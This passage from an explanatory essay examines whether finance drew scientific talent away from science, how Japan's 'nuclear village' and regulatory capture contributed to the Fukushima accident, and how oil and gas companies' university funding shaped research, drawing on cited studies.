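The gap could reflect influence or selection. Researchers may fear for their promotion, or people who believe in policy intervention may choose to work at central banks while sceptics stay in universities. Fabo and colleagues think the link with careers suggests that influence plays a role, and they have no direct evidence of selection. But the link is consistent with both, because a bank that promotes economists with favourable findings gives the others an incentive to change theirs and also moves believers into senior posts. Disclosure can't remove either effect, and readers already knew who employed these researchers, since central bank researchers normally put their employer's name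 on the first page.

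## Did high pay in finance draw talent away from science?

High pay probably helped the finance industry attract a growing share of American scientists and engineers, but the evidence that this harmed science or the wider economy is mixed. While banks were paying economists for advice, banks and investment funds were also hiring physicists, engineers and mathematicians for their skill with numbers. In 2016 President Obama complained in *The Economist* that too many potential physicists and engineers were "shifting money around in the financial sector". He was worried about something like depletion, but across a whole economy instead of a single field.

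### When a move does harm

The theory behind this worry comes from William Baumol (1990) and from Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1991). They argued that able people go where they can earn the most, and that the economy suffers if the best-paid work is rent-seeking, or capturing wealth that others have created. Murphy and his colleagues compared countries, treating the share of students in engineering as a sign of productive work and the share in law as a sign of rent-seeking. Marin and Vona (2017), in *Finance and the Misallocation of Scientific, Engineering and Mathematical Talent*, report that countries with a larger share of engineering students grew faster and those with a larger share of law students grew more slowly. But a fast-growing economy also gives students a reason to choose engineering.

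Suppose a scientist earns *p* a year in a laboratory, where her work is worth *v* to everyone it affects, including herself and her employer. A fund offers her *P* for work worth *V*. If she cares only about money, she moves when the fund pays more. Society loses when her new work is worth less than her old work. A harmful move therefore meets two conditions:

*P* > *p* and *V* < *v*

Both can be true because her salary doesn't reflect everything her work does for other people. Say the laboratory pays her $100,000 a year and her work is worth $250,000 to society, so other people get $150,000 of the benefit. The fund pays her $180,000 to make its trades slightly faster than its rivals' trades. Much of the profit comes at the rivals' expense, so her work there is worth only $120,000 to society, $60,000 less than her pay. If she moves, she gains $80,000 and everyone else loses $210,000, leaving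 society $130,000 a year worse off.

Now suppose the fund pays her the same salary to judge which battery companies deserve investment. Few financiers understand batteries, so this work is worth $300,000, and society gains $50,000 a year. Her pay rises by $80,000 in both cases, so high pay in finance isn't enough to show that talent is in the wrong place. Thomas Philippon (2010) reached a similar conclusion with a model in which engineers need financiers to fund their companies. In his model, the best policy may be to tax finance or to subsidise it, depending on whether the economy benefits more from extra entrepreneurs or extra investment.

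### The finance wage premium

The extra pay that people earn in finance, compared with similar people elsewhere, is called the finance wage premium. Philippon and Ariell Reshef (2012) measured it with a century of US census data. Among people with postgraduate degrees, financiers earned less than 5 percent more than engineers in 1980 and over 30 percent more by the early 2000s, according to Shu (2016) in *Innovating in Science and Engineering or "Cashing In" on Wall Street?*

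Economists disagree about what explains the pay premium in finance. Vallee and Celerier used a pay survey covering 7 percent of France's graduate engineers. They judged talent partly by how long each student had prepared for the entrance exams, assuming that someone who gets into a top school after one year is probably more able than someone who needs three. They found that pay rises more with talent in finance than in other industries, perhaps because a gifted person can apply the same skill to a very large sum of money. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) measured talent with military aptitude tests and found no link between talent and the premium, which suggests that finance workers were sharing in rents. Both findings could be right, since the French study looked at engineers and the other used a general test of ability.

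*Careers in Finance* (Ellul, Pagano and Scognamiglio, 2026) compared the risk-adjusted value of whole careers and found a sizable premium in asset management and investment banking. The premium was smaller for later generations of entrants, especially compared with high-tech careers. People starting work treated finance and high tech as substitutes, and high tech now includes AI research.

### How many scientists moved?

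The best figures on the movement of science graduates into finance come from Marin and Vona (2023), *Finance and the reallocation of scientific, engineering and mathematical talent*, the published successor to their 2017 paper. They estimate that finance's share of the hours worked by US science and engineering graduates rose from 4 percent in 1980 to 6.8 percent in 2019, and from 3.5 to 6.9 percent among those with postgraduate education. Finance's share of all hours worked in the economy stayed at about 5 percent.

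The figures before 2009 are partly estimates, because the surveys did not yet record what people had studied. Marin and Vona assumed that science graduates made up the same share of the graduates in each job and industry before 2009 as they did in 2009–2019. They think this slightly understates the growth in finance.

A larger share for finance doesn't mean that other industries had fewer scientists. The number of graduates was growing too, and people with science and engineering degrees came to do more of the work almost everywhere:

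| Industry | Share of hours worked by science and engineering graduates, 1980 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| High-tech manufacturing | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Knowledge-intensive business services | 22.0% | 34.1% |
| Rest of the economy | 2.8% | 4.6% |

Finance grew fastest, but from a low base. High-tech manufacturers more than doubled their share, although they might have hired more scientists without competition from banks.

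Marin and Vona found that the pull of finance was strongest for people between 35 and 45. So finance was attracting experienced people as well as new graduates, and the experienced people would have been harder for their employers to replace. Technical skills go out of date, which lowers pay, and moving to finance seems to be one way to avoid that loss. A science graduate in a technical job earned about 30 percent more in finance than in a similar job elsewhere, or 14 percent more if half of the gap reflects differences in ability.

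The 2017 paper, by Marin and Vona, also estimated how productivity would have grown between 1980 and 2014 if science and engineering talent had not shifted toward finance. They concluded that manufacturing had lost 6.6 percent of productivity growth in total because of the shift, and high-tech manufacturing 9.7 percent. The loss for the whole economy was only about 1.1 percent. They suggested making it more expensive for financial firms to employ science and engineering graduates.

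The 2023 article omits that estimate and replaces "misallocation" in the earlier paper's title with "reallocation". In their conclusion, Marin and Vona write that they "left unanswered" whether the drain reduced innovation and productivity elsewhere. They also mention a possible benefit, since two industries that hire similar people can create a larger pool of workers for both. The omission doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, but the estimate can't be cited as a finding of the published article.

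### Did growth or invention suffer?

If finance takes talent from other industries, deregulating finance should hurt the industries that most need skilled people. Christiane Kneer (2013) found that skill-intensive manufacturing did grow more slowly after governments deregulated finance. Cecchetti and Kharroubi (2015) similarly found that credit booms did more damage to productivity in manufacturing industries that do a lot of research. Both results fit a brain drain, but they could also arise if banks in a boom prefer lending against property to lending for research, which would hurt the same industries even if no scientists changed jobs.

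In *Finance, Talent Allocation, and Growth*, D'Acunto and Frésard (2019) used data on 13 sectors in 24 countries between 1970 and 2005 to try to measure the gap that the theory describes between what finance pays and what it contributes. For each country, they calculated how much faster graduates' pay had grown in finance than overall, then subtracted the growth in finance's relative value added. Finance's value added is the value of its services minus what it buys from other sectors. A positive result means that pay in finance grew faster than its measured contribution.

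Graduates moved into finance when this gap widened, especially from innovative sectors, but the effect was small. After a fairly large increase in the gap (one standard deviation over five years), the share of graduates in the workforce outside finance, which averaged 16 percent, was half a percentage point lower. In the fifth of cases with the widest gaps, it was 1.5 points lower. D'Acunto and Frésard found no link between the gap and later economic growth, patents, scientific articles or the number of students choosing science and engineering.

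This is the best evidence against the idea that finance seriously damaged science, but it has weaknesses. If banks overcharge their customers, their value added goes up, so some rent-seeking may count as a contribution. D'Acunto and Frésard acknowledge this, but reply that value added in finance tends to grow where countries allocate capital efficiently. They also count every graduate as skilled, so a physicist and a history graduate have equal weight. D'Acunto and Frésard (2018), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the pay data exclude gains from stock options and the earnings of business owners. The data are therefore least reliable for partners of hedge funds and private equity firms, whose pay causes much of the worry about talent.

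Some critics care only about whether finance drew away the most gifted people. One reply is that growth data would also reflect the loss of these people. If losing them had hurt growth, growth should have been lower when finance pay was unusually high. But so many things affect a country's growth that a real loss of scientific talent could be too small to detect.

### The strongest students

Shu studied gifted people directly, using records of students who graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1994 and 2012. Among science and engineering students, those with grades one standard deviation higher went on to produce about 40 percent more patents. Students with better grades were also less likely to go into finance. In the classes of 2006 to 2008, when finance was at its peak, students with grades one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points less likely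 to take a first job in finance, compared with an average of 8.8 percent who did.

The strongest MIT students mostly went to graduate school. Students who went into finance had about the same grades as those who took jobs at science and engineering companies, but were more likely to have joined a fraternity or sorority or played varsity sports. Shu thinks that finance may value general analytical and social skills more than deep knowledge of one subject, or that the best scientists may prefer science.

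To check whether MIT was unusual, Shu traced the careers of 462 top scorers in the Putnam Competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The five highest scorers each year were significantly less likely than the others to have worked in finance, and more likely to hold academic or research jobs.

Shu also studied the 2008 financial crisis, when finance jobs suddenly became scarce. Students who were in their first year at the time became more likely to choose science or engineering over management or economics. Only 3 to 4 percent of the class seem to have switched, and their academic records on entering MIT were below the class average. So the prospect of a finance job affects what students choose to study, but it has the least effect on those with the best records.

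Shu's evidence on grades mainly covers first jobs, so it may miss scientists who leave later. In physics, 1.4 percent of graduates went straight into finance, but 9.5 percent were working there several years later. Patents are also a poor measure of the work of mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who rarely file any.

Gupta and Hacamo came to a less reassuring conclusion about engineers. They compared engineers who had studied the same subject at the same school but graduated a year apart, according to *Brain Drain* (2022), Plausibly Exogenous' summary of their research design. These engineers had nearly the same training, but some graduated when finance was paying relatively more. D'Acunto and Frésard report that Gupta and Hacamo found that when the local financial industry was growing faster, engineers were more likely to work in finance and less likely to produce patents.

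### Why the answers differ

Shu's findings are compatible with Gupta and Hacamo's. Shu shows that finance did not take the best MIT students on average, but engineers with ordinary grades can still invent things. The students in the bottom quarter of Shu's sample produced more than a third as many patents as those in the top quarter. If high pay persuades some of them to choose finance, science loses their inventions even though its strongest researchers stay. To measure the harm, economists need to study the people whose choice depends on pay, who may be quite different from the typical person in finance.

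Averages can also hide how much depends on a few people. About 13 percent of the science and engineering students in the older classes Shu studied had a patent by 2013, and those who did had four on average. If ten of these students, chosen at random, had gone into finance, eight or nine would probably not have patented anything by 2013 anyway, so almost all of the loss would come from the other one or two.

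The harm also depends on who replaces the people who leave. In the example of the scientist who takes the trading job, suppose the laboratory replaces her with someone whose previous work was worth $130,000 and whose work in the laboratory is worth $230,000. Society then loses $30,000 a year instead of $130,000. This may partly explain why D'Acunto and Frésard found so little harm across whole economies, where many people can move up to fill a gap. A study that follows only the engineers who leave does not measure the work of their replacements.

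### What a drain means for independent scrutiny

These studies measured productivity, growth and patents, but none counted independent experts. Losing scientific talent can be very different from losing independent experts. An engineer who leaves a university for a car company still works in engineering, so Shu would not count her as a loss to science, but she can no longer judge that company's cars independently. A physicist who studied distant galaxies and then joins a hedge fund may be a loss to science without weakening the scrutiny of any industry.

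Independent scrutiny can suffer even when an economy loses little scientific talent overall. Suppose a regulator relies on three outside specialists who can check how banks value a complicated kind of bond. If 3 percent of all financial mathematicians leave for banks at random, there is about a 9 percent chance that the regulator loses at least one of the three. But a bank that trades those bonds wants people who understand them, so the three specialists are likely to be among the first to get offers. They may also be hard to replace. In Shu's data, final-year grades predicted patents best, which suggests that inventing requires deep knowledge of one subject. Checking another expert's work probably does too.

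A field can lose a third of its members and still check an industry's claims well if the right people stay and can get the data, so large losses don't prove that scrutiny has failed.

Regulation may increase the finance industry's demand for experts. Makridis and Rossi (2018), in *Rise of the 'Quants' in Financial Services*, studied why financial firms hired more science and engineering graduates even as the extra pay finance offered for those degrees declined after 2011. They argue that only the growth of regulation explains both trends. If they are right, a new rule can create jobs at banks for the same people the regulator needs to enforce it.

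Many scientists will turn down higher pay to keep doing research they enjoy. Shu cites a study by Scott Stern (2004), which found that early-career biologists would accept lower pay to do independent research. That preference may have kept many of the best scientists out of banks, which could offer them plenty of money but usually not work in their own field. It will probably do less to keep them out of drug companies and frontier labs, which can offer both.

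## What part did Japan's "nuclear village" play in the Fukushima accident?

The "nuclear village" is a Japanese nickname for the power companies, reactor makers, officials, politicians, academics and journalists who together promoted nuclear energy. Some members understood the danger that led to the Fukushima accident, but the ties between them left nobody both able and willing to make the plant's owner act.

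On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the seawall of the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. The water flooded switchboards and emergency generators, many of them in basements. Without power, the operators could not cool the reactors, and three melted down. Nobody died directly from radiation, according to the *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, a review by the think tank Asia Pacific Initiative. But as many as 160,000 people had to leave their homes, and the review puts deaths connected with the earthquake and the evacuation in Fukushima Prefecture at 2,301.

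### Ties within the village

A nuclear engineer in Japan had few possible employers outside this network. The Diplomat's 2025 article *The Challenge to Japan’s Nuclear Restart* places 200 to 300 university scholars at the core of the village. Many knew one another personally, and they helped their students find jobs at power companies, manufacturers and government agencies. A professor who fell out with the industry could therefore damage his students' prospects as well as his own.

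Professors also received money from the industry. In January 2012 the *Asahi Shimbun* reported that nuclear companies and related bodies had donated about 85 million yen over five years to 24 of the 89 members and reviewers of the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the government's safety guidelines. That averages about 700,000 yen a year each, a modest sum for a laboratory. Yoichi Funabashi, a former editor of the paper who organised a private inquiry into the accident, decided not to work with a university because the power industry funded so many universities.

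The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Funabashi's group identified two further weaknesses, according to *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of the inquiries into the accident. The power companies had far more money and technical knowledge than the regulators, and the civil service preferred generalists to specialists, so officials found it hard to build up expertise.

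Senior officials often took well-paid jobs in industries they had overseen, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Toru Ishida became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011, four months after retiring as head of the government's energy agency. People also moved from industry into politics. Tokio Kano rose through TEPCO's nuclear division, spent 12 years in parliament helping to write pro-nuclear energy policy, and then returned to the company as an adviser.

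In 2011 the Associated Press checked the backgrounds of 95 officials and advisory panel members at three nuclear regulatory bodies and found that 26 had ties to the industry or to groups that promoted nuclear power (The Washington Times, 2011). Most of the promotional groups ran on government money, so a tie did not always mean industry pay. A spokesman for the power industry's research institute said panels needed insiders because the subject was so specialised. That is a better reason to consult insiders than to let them help set the rules.

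The village also had influence over the media. The companies bought a great deal of advertising and, according to The Diplomat, threatened to withdraw it over critical coverage. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO's chairman was in China, entertaining guests from some of Japan's largest media organisations.

### The critics

The best-known academic critics were six researchers at Kyoto University's reactor institute in Kumatori, near Osaka. In the 1970s they gave scientific help to residents who sued to stop a reactor at Ikata, and later ran public seminars on nuclear safety for decades. None of the "Kumatori six" became a full professor. Hiroaki Koide and Tetsuji Imanaka still held the junior rank of assistant professor when they retired in their sixties.

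Careers like these could easily have discouraged younger engineers from speaking out, though slow promotion can have other causes. The university did not dismiss the six or stop them from publishing, and Koide has said that his low rank left him free to study what he liked. This looks more like selection than silence, in the terms used earlier, because the critics could still express their views but had little influence on official decisions. In court, residents won only two of 14 lawsuits against reactors before the accident, and higher courts overturned both rulings.

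Some critics did get a seat on a panel. The seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi, who had warned in 1997 that an earthquake could set off a nuclear disaster, helped revise the government's seismic guidelines. He resigned in 2006 because he thought the new version was too weak.

The Kumatori six mostly worked on reactors and radiation, so listening to them might not have corrected the tsunami estimate. The tsunami warnings came from government seismologists and TEPCO's own engineers.

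### How TEPCO handled the tsunami warnings

In February 2002 a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. Parliament's inquiry later found that power companies had paid for the research behind it, and that more than half of the subcommittee's members came from those companies or bodies linked to them. TEPCO used this method for Fukushima and assumed that no major tsunami earthquake would occur off the local coast. It estimated a tsunami height of about 5.7 metres at the plant, where reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

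Five months later the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could cause a tsunami anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, but TEPCO kept its estimate.

In 2006 the government revised its seismic guidelines, and NISA asked the companies to check their existing plants against them. TEPCO's civil engineers decided they had to use the headquarters' forecast, and in spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The engineers began to study seawalls and breakwaters.

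On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast. TEPCO would keep the old height until the study ended. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, later testified that he "lost heart". His manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as a way to buy time. Another senior manager told prosecutors that there had been no particular scientific grounds for rejecting the engineers' view.

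The following year the engineers proposed a team from several departments to work on the problem. The water level was still unknown because Muto had postponed the decision. A colleague told Sakai that busy manufacturers could not plan without knowing it, and Sakai had to agree.

The Asia Pacific Initiative's account, which draws on evidence from later trials, also shows that the civil engineers had little standing. Reactor specialists held most of the important jobs, and the civil engineers apparently had only two chances to discuss tsunamis with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could meet senior people in the smoking room.

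TEPCO's managers may have sincerely believed that a huge tsunami was very unlikely. By the end of 2010, its engineers may have put the chance of one reaching the level of reactors 1 to 4 at slightly less than 1 in 10,000 a year, or just under 0.4 percent over 40 years. But nuclear designers usually ignore only events they expect less than once in a million years, and some of TEPCO's engineers took it for granted that a flood at that level would knock out the power. TEPCO had publicly announced that severe damage to a containment vessel, the barrier that holds in radioactive material, would occur about once in 100 million years at each of the four reactors, but its calculation left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

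NISA also received a direct warning in June 2009, when the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked one of its panels why TEPCO had not taken proper account of a giant tsunami that struck the region in 869. NISA accepted TEPCO's interim safety report the next month and left the tsunami question for the final report. Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018) report in *Examining Regulatory Capture* that TEPCO then moved its deadline for the final report from June 2009 to January 2016, and that NISA tacitly agreed.

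NISA had no clear legal power to force an old plant to meet new standards. It also did not receive TEPCO's tsunami estimate of 15.7 metres until 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. On 3 March, TEPCO and other companies had asked officials to change the wording on past tsunamis in a new government forecast. The officials added a sentence saying there was too little data to tell whether earthquakes like the one in 869 had happened repeatedly. TEPCO says it only wanted the text to be accurate.

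The civil engineers' subcommittee matters mainly because it gave TEPCO a respectable reason to wait. One of Takao's colleagues expected the new study to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, so TEPCO only needed the experts to take a long time, not to reach a false conclusion.

### The inquiries

Four major Japanese inquiries reported in 2012, and they agreed on more than their sponsors had expected.

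| Inquiry set up by | Immediate cause | Why the plant was unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Tsunami, but the earthquake may also have damaged reactor 1 | Collusion between TEPCO, regulators and government |
| Cabinet | Tsunami | Poor preparation by TEPCO and regulators, and a "myth of safety" |
| Funabashi's foundation | Tsunami, with earthquake damage unlikely | Decades of promotion, the same myth, and weak regulators |
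| TEPCO | Tsunami | Nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of this size |

The parliamentary commission, which interviewed more than 1,000 people, was the harshest. It was the first that Japan's National Diet had set up with legal powers and independence from the bureaucracy, and its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, was a professor of medicine from outside the nuclear field. The commission called the accident "man-made" and a typical case of regulatory capture. It found that regulators and companies shared an interest in keeping reactors running and avoiding lawsuits. The companies' trade body, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, had lobbied to weaken or delay new rules.

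The cabinet's inquiry criticised NISA's preparation but said little about the agency's ties to the industry. Funabashi's group argued that officials had played down risks since the 1950s to win public support, and had then avoided evacuation drills and other precautions because these would have alarmed people.

TEPCO's inquiry shows how little an outside review can add if the company controls it. Eight employees carried out the inquiry, and TEPCO appointed a panel of seven outside experts to verify their work. The panel's chairman, Genki Yagawa, admitted that he had attended none of the hundreds of interviews and compared himself to a private tutor with no authority. In 2013, under new management, TEPCO dropped its main defence and conceded that it should have prevented the accident.

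Foreign analysts mostly agreed that the accident was avoidable. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) concluded that TEPCO and NISA had lagged behind international standards, partly because they paid too little attention to evidence that tsunamis struck about once every thousand years.

### Capture, culture, law or misjudgement?

In his preface to the English edition of the report, Kurokawa called the accident "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as reflexive obedience. Gerald Curtis, an American scholar of Japanese politics, replied that blaming culture is "the ultimate cop-out", because then nobody has to take responsibility.

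The Japan Atomic Power Company's response to the same warnings supports Curtis. TEPCO owned part of this company and sent engineers to work there. Takao explained the new forecast to Japan Atomic Power's staff in July 2008, and by September 2009 the company had waterproofed buildings at its Tokai Daini plant for 33 million yen, a tiny sum for a power company. A national habit of obedience can't explain why one Japanese company acted and another did not. TEPCO's own culture may explain part of the difference, since Sakai warned his staff never to bring a proposal to a meeting before most departments had privately agreed to it.

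Others put more weight on the law, which did not require companies to bring old plants up to new standards. The legal scholar Mark Ramseyer has pointed out that a power company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so taxpayers bear most of the cost of a very large accident. This gives a company too little reason to guard against rare disasters, even if its regulator is honest. But the power companies had resisted stricter rules, so the weakness of the law is also partly evidence of capture.

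The courts have been the most sympathetic to the view that TEPCO simply misjudged an uncertain risk. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former executives, including Muto, because it did not accept that they could have predicted such a tsunami. The Supreme Court made the acquittals final in 2025. The acquittals mean only that prosecutors had not proved a crime, not that the decision was sensible.

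A 2022 Supreme Court ruling is a more serious challenge to the view that the village was to blame. The court held that the state did not have to compensate evacuees, because the accident would probably have happened even if the government had ordered TEPCO to act. It reasoned that TEPCO would have built a seawall for the tsunami it had estimated, and the real one was larger and came from a different direction. If that is right, a stricter regulator would probably not have prevented the accident. But the argument assumes that TEPCO would have done little besides build a seawall. Watertight doors and a spare power supply on higher ground do not depend on predicting a tsunami's direction. In 2017, a district court in Maebashi found that moving the backup power equipment uphill would have prevented the accident.

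Misjudgement therefore explains TEPCO's decision in July 2008 fairly well, because managers who knew little about tsunamis overruled people who did. Capture better explains why nobody outside the company ended the delay for almost three years. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission during the accident, told parliament in 2012 that officials had wasted their time looking for excuses not to adopt foreign safety measures. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires evidence of the industry's intent, and the federation's lobbying provides some.

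### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The NRA belongs to the environment ministry, but its commissioners have the legal power to make their own rules. It can order old plants to meet new standards and shut those that don't comply. A "no-return" rule stops its staff from going back to the ministries that promote nuclear power, and the NRA publishes minutes of its meetings with companies.

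The rules on commissioners are less strict in practice. The law bars current executives and employees of nuclear businesses from serving. In 2012 the government added a guideline against appointing anyone who had recently worked for a nuclear company or received significant fees from one. A new government set the guideline aside in 2014 and appointed Satoru Tanaka, a nuclear engineer who had received industry money. The Diplomat calls the legal bar "largely meaningless" because many commissioners have worked in the industry. It also reports that the government found the nuclear village almost impossible to dismantle, since nearly every nuclear expert had some link to it. Excluding them all would have left Japan with hardly anyone to regulate its reactors.

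In *Creating the “shape of this country”*, the concluding chapter of the ten-year review, Kazuto Suzuki argues that the NRA now has nearly the opposite problem, because its independence has turned into "isolation". The NRA sets requirements, and companies do what they must to meet them. TEPCO put 42 fire engines at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant after the accident. One of its executives called the number "extremely irrational" but said the company had accepted the regulator's demands because the engines cost little. George Apostolakis, a former US nuclear regulator, thinks the NRA made its rules so strict because it had to show the public that it was independent.

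Suzuki fears that this will create a new safety myth, in which companies stop thinking about any danger that isn't in the rules. Informal conversation might help, but it was also how companies once weakened the rules. For that reason, the NRA's first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, wanted all discussions with companies to be public. Even so, newspapers reported in 2020 that commissioners had met officials privately to settle a policy on volcanic ash before discussing it in public.

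Kurokawa and Ninomiya dismiss the reforms as cosmetic. Kurokawa is not a neutral judge, because the government adopted only some of his commission's recommendations. His criticism is also hard to reconcile with the fact that the reforms gave the regulator the power to enforce new standards on old plants, which NISA never had. He is more persuasive about parliament, which lost interest in monitoring the regulator soon after his commission reported.

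The NRA's decisions are better evidence of its independence than its members' careers are. By January 2025 it had allowed 14 reactors to restart. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under a reactor at Tsuruga. In January 2026 it suspended its review of the Hamaoka plant after the owner, Chubu Electric, admitted that it might have manipulated its earthquake data. The NRA was willing to confront a large power company, but its reviewers had relied on that company's data for years.

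## What did oil and gas companies gain from ties to universities?

Oil and gas companies gained accurate science and benefited from the reputations of well-known universities. Some of their contracts also kept experts from speaking. It is less clear whether their money changed university researchers' conclusions. Like Japan's power companies, they paid many of the people who understood their industry best, but they also had to persuade newspapers, legislators and courts.

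### Exxon's climate research

In 1978 Henry Shaw, a scientist at Exxon, argued that the company needed a research team credible enough to bring it bad news about carbon dioxide. Exxon equipped an oil tanker to measure the gas in air and seawater, with help from scientists at Columbia University. In the 1980s its researchers began building climate models, usually with academic co-authors.

The models predicted warming well. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected all the temperature projections they could find in ExxonMobil's internal documents and its scientists' papers from 1977 to 2003. They found 16, of which 12 came from models that the company's scientists had built or run. Ten of the 16 were statistically consistent with the warming that followed. That rose to 12 after the researchers adjusted for wrong guesses about future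 emissions.

| | Exxon's 16 projections | 18 academic and government projections |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |
| Uncertainty | ±21% | ±16% |

(A skill score of 100 percent means a perfect forecast, and zero means a forecast no better than assuming that the temperature would not change.)

Exxon's managers couldn't know in 1982 that these projections would turn out to be right. But their scientists never suggested that there might be no human-caused warming, and they reported about as much uncertainty as other researchers did.

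Exxon disclosed some of its findings, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that it chose not to. Of the 12 documents that contain the projections, seven were internal memos and five were peer-reviewed publications, the first from 1985. Exxon's scientists could publish, but their papers reached far fewer people than the company's advertisements and chief executives did.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 187 papers, internal documents and paid newspaper columns. About 80 percent of the papers and internal documents accepted that people were warming the climate, while about 80 percent of the columns expressed doubt, according to a summary by Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics. The comparison is weaker because many of the columns came from Mobil, which was a separate company until 1999, while Exxon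 had done the early research.

That objection doesn't apply to what ExxonMobil said after the merger. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said the models weren't good enough to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's 1982 projection put the difference in warming at 1.3°C. Tillerson may have been thinking of effects that are harder to predict, such as changes in rainfall, but he didn't say so.

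Supran and Oreskes disclose in the 2023 article that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. This gives them a conflict of interest too, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

Exxon's case shows that scientists can work for an industry and still do honest, accurate research. It also shows that their research may do little to help the public if other people speak for the company.

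### Money for university energy centres

Universities offered oil and gas companies a reputation for independence that a company laboratory could not. In 2002 ExxonMobil pledged $100 million to a climate and energy project at Stanford, and BP has funded a carbon research programme at Princeton since 2000. MIT's Energy Initiative has raised more than $1 billion since 2006, about 45 percent of it from oil and gas companies, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*. The Australia Institute's *Fossil-fuelled universities* reports that 26 of Australia's 37 public universities take money from fossil fuel companies.

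Some internal documents show what the companies wanted. In a 1998 strategy memo, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade body, recommended building relationships with scientists whose research already supported its position. Twenty years later, a BP presentation proposed spending $1.1 million in a year on university white papers that would present gas as "a friend to renewables", the news site Floodlight reported after a congressional investigation. The proposal doesn't show that BP got the papers it wanted.

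*Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 35 publications on the industry's ties to universities, 14 of them academic and the rest mostly by campaign groups, students and staff. Some of the contracts they describe restricted what researchers could publish, gave sponsors first rights to inventions or let sponsors control the governing board. One of the publications, a 2010 report by Jennifer Washburn, examined ten large agreements between universities and energy companies. In nine of them, academics lacked a majority on the main governing body, and in eight the sponsors could fully control which research proposals received money.

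A sponsor with enough control over a programme can shape it without changing its results. At the University of Calgary, the pipeline company Enbridge could stop funding a business school centre if it was dissatisfied. It also sought a say in the centre's staffing, student awards and board membership. The university's president sat on Enbridge's board at the time.

The review's clearest evidence of direct influence comes from another Canadian case. Warren Kindzierski, a public health professor in Alberta, concluded that coal plants did not harm the health of people living nearby. Emails released under a freedom of information request showed that the coal company TransAlta had helped assign, review and publicise the work, and that Kindzierski had asked it to comment on drafts. TransAlta then used the research to lobby against a phase-out of coal.

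Companies may also influence what researchers study. Of 82 publications from industry-sponsored energy centres at Rice and Oxford, 74 concerned markets, geopolitical disputes or security, and only five concerned renewable energy. At the universities of Alberta and Calgary, more than 60 percent of one federal agency's funding for energy and environmental research between 1999 and 2015 went to fossil fuel-related work. Holman and Bruner's model would predict something like this if public agencies reward researchers whom industry has already made productive. But Alberta's economy depends on oil, so its government and universities had their own reasons to study it.

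### Do sponsored centres favour gas?

In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) tried to measure bias in what university energy centres write. They looked at writing on natural gas because experts disagree about its place in climate policy. Burning it causes less local pollution than burning coal, but it is mostly methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines.

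The researchers gathered 1,706 reports that 26 university centres in the United States, Britain and Canada published between 2009 and 2020. They separated three centres with large, publicly disclosed fossil fuel donations, at Columbia, MIT and Stanford, from the other 23. A program called VADER then scored how positive or negative the wording was in more than a million sentences.

The three sponsored centres wrote more positively about gas than about renewable energy. Their sentences about gas were as positive as those of the American Gas Association, which exists to promote it. The other 23 centres were more neutral about gas and more positive about solar and hydro power, according to Gizmodo's *How Oil & Gas Funding Distorts Energy Research*.

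Jason Bordoff, founding director of Columbia's energy centre, and the Columbia economist Geoffrey Heal criticised the study in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025). They point out that VADER scores the tone of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas, so it gave a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." About a third of the 1,556 extracts from Columbia's reports weren't proper sentences, and included tables, page headers and footnotes. When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT about the same extracts, it classed 24 percent as positive about gas, compared with VADER's 68 percent.

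These faults are serious, but they don't settle the matter. VADER rated even plain facts about gas as positive, which makes it a poor tool for comparing gas with wind or solar. But the same error would affect every centre, so it can't easily explain differences between them. Bordoff and Heal rescored only Columbia's extracts, so their figures can't show whether Columbia is more favourable to gas than other universities are.

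Their objection to the comparison group is stronger, because Columbia's centre writes about gas markets and Russian pipelines, while many of the others concentrate on climate and sustainability. A shorter critique, *Comments on Almond et al* (2025), adds that the less sponsored centres were more favourable to oil than the sponsored ones. This weakens the case that the donors bought goodwill, because most of the donors earn more from oil than from gas.

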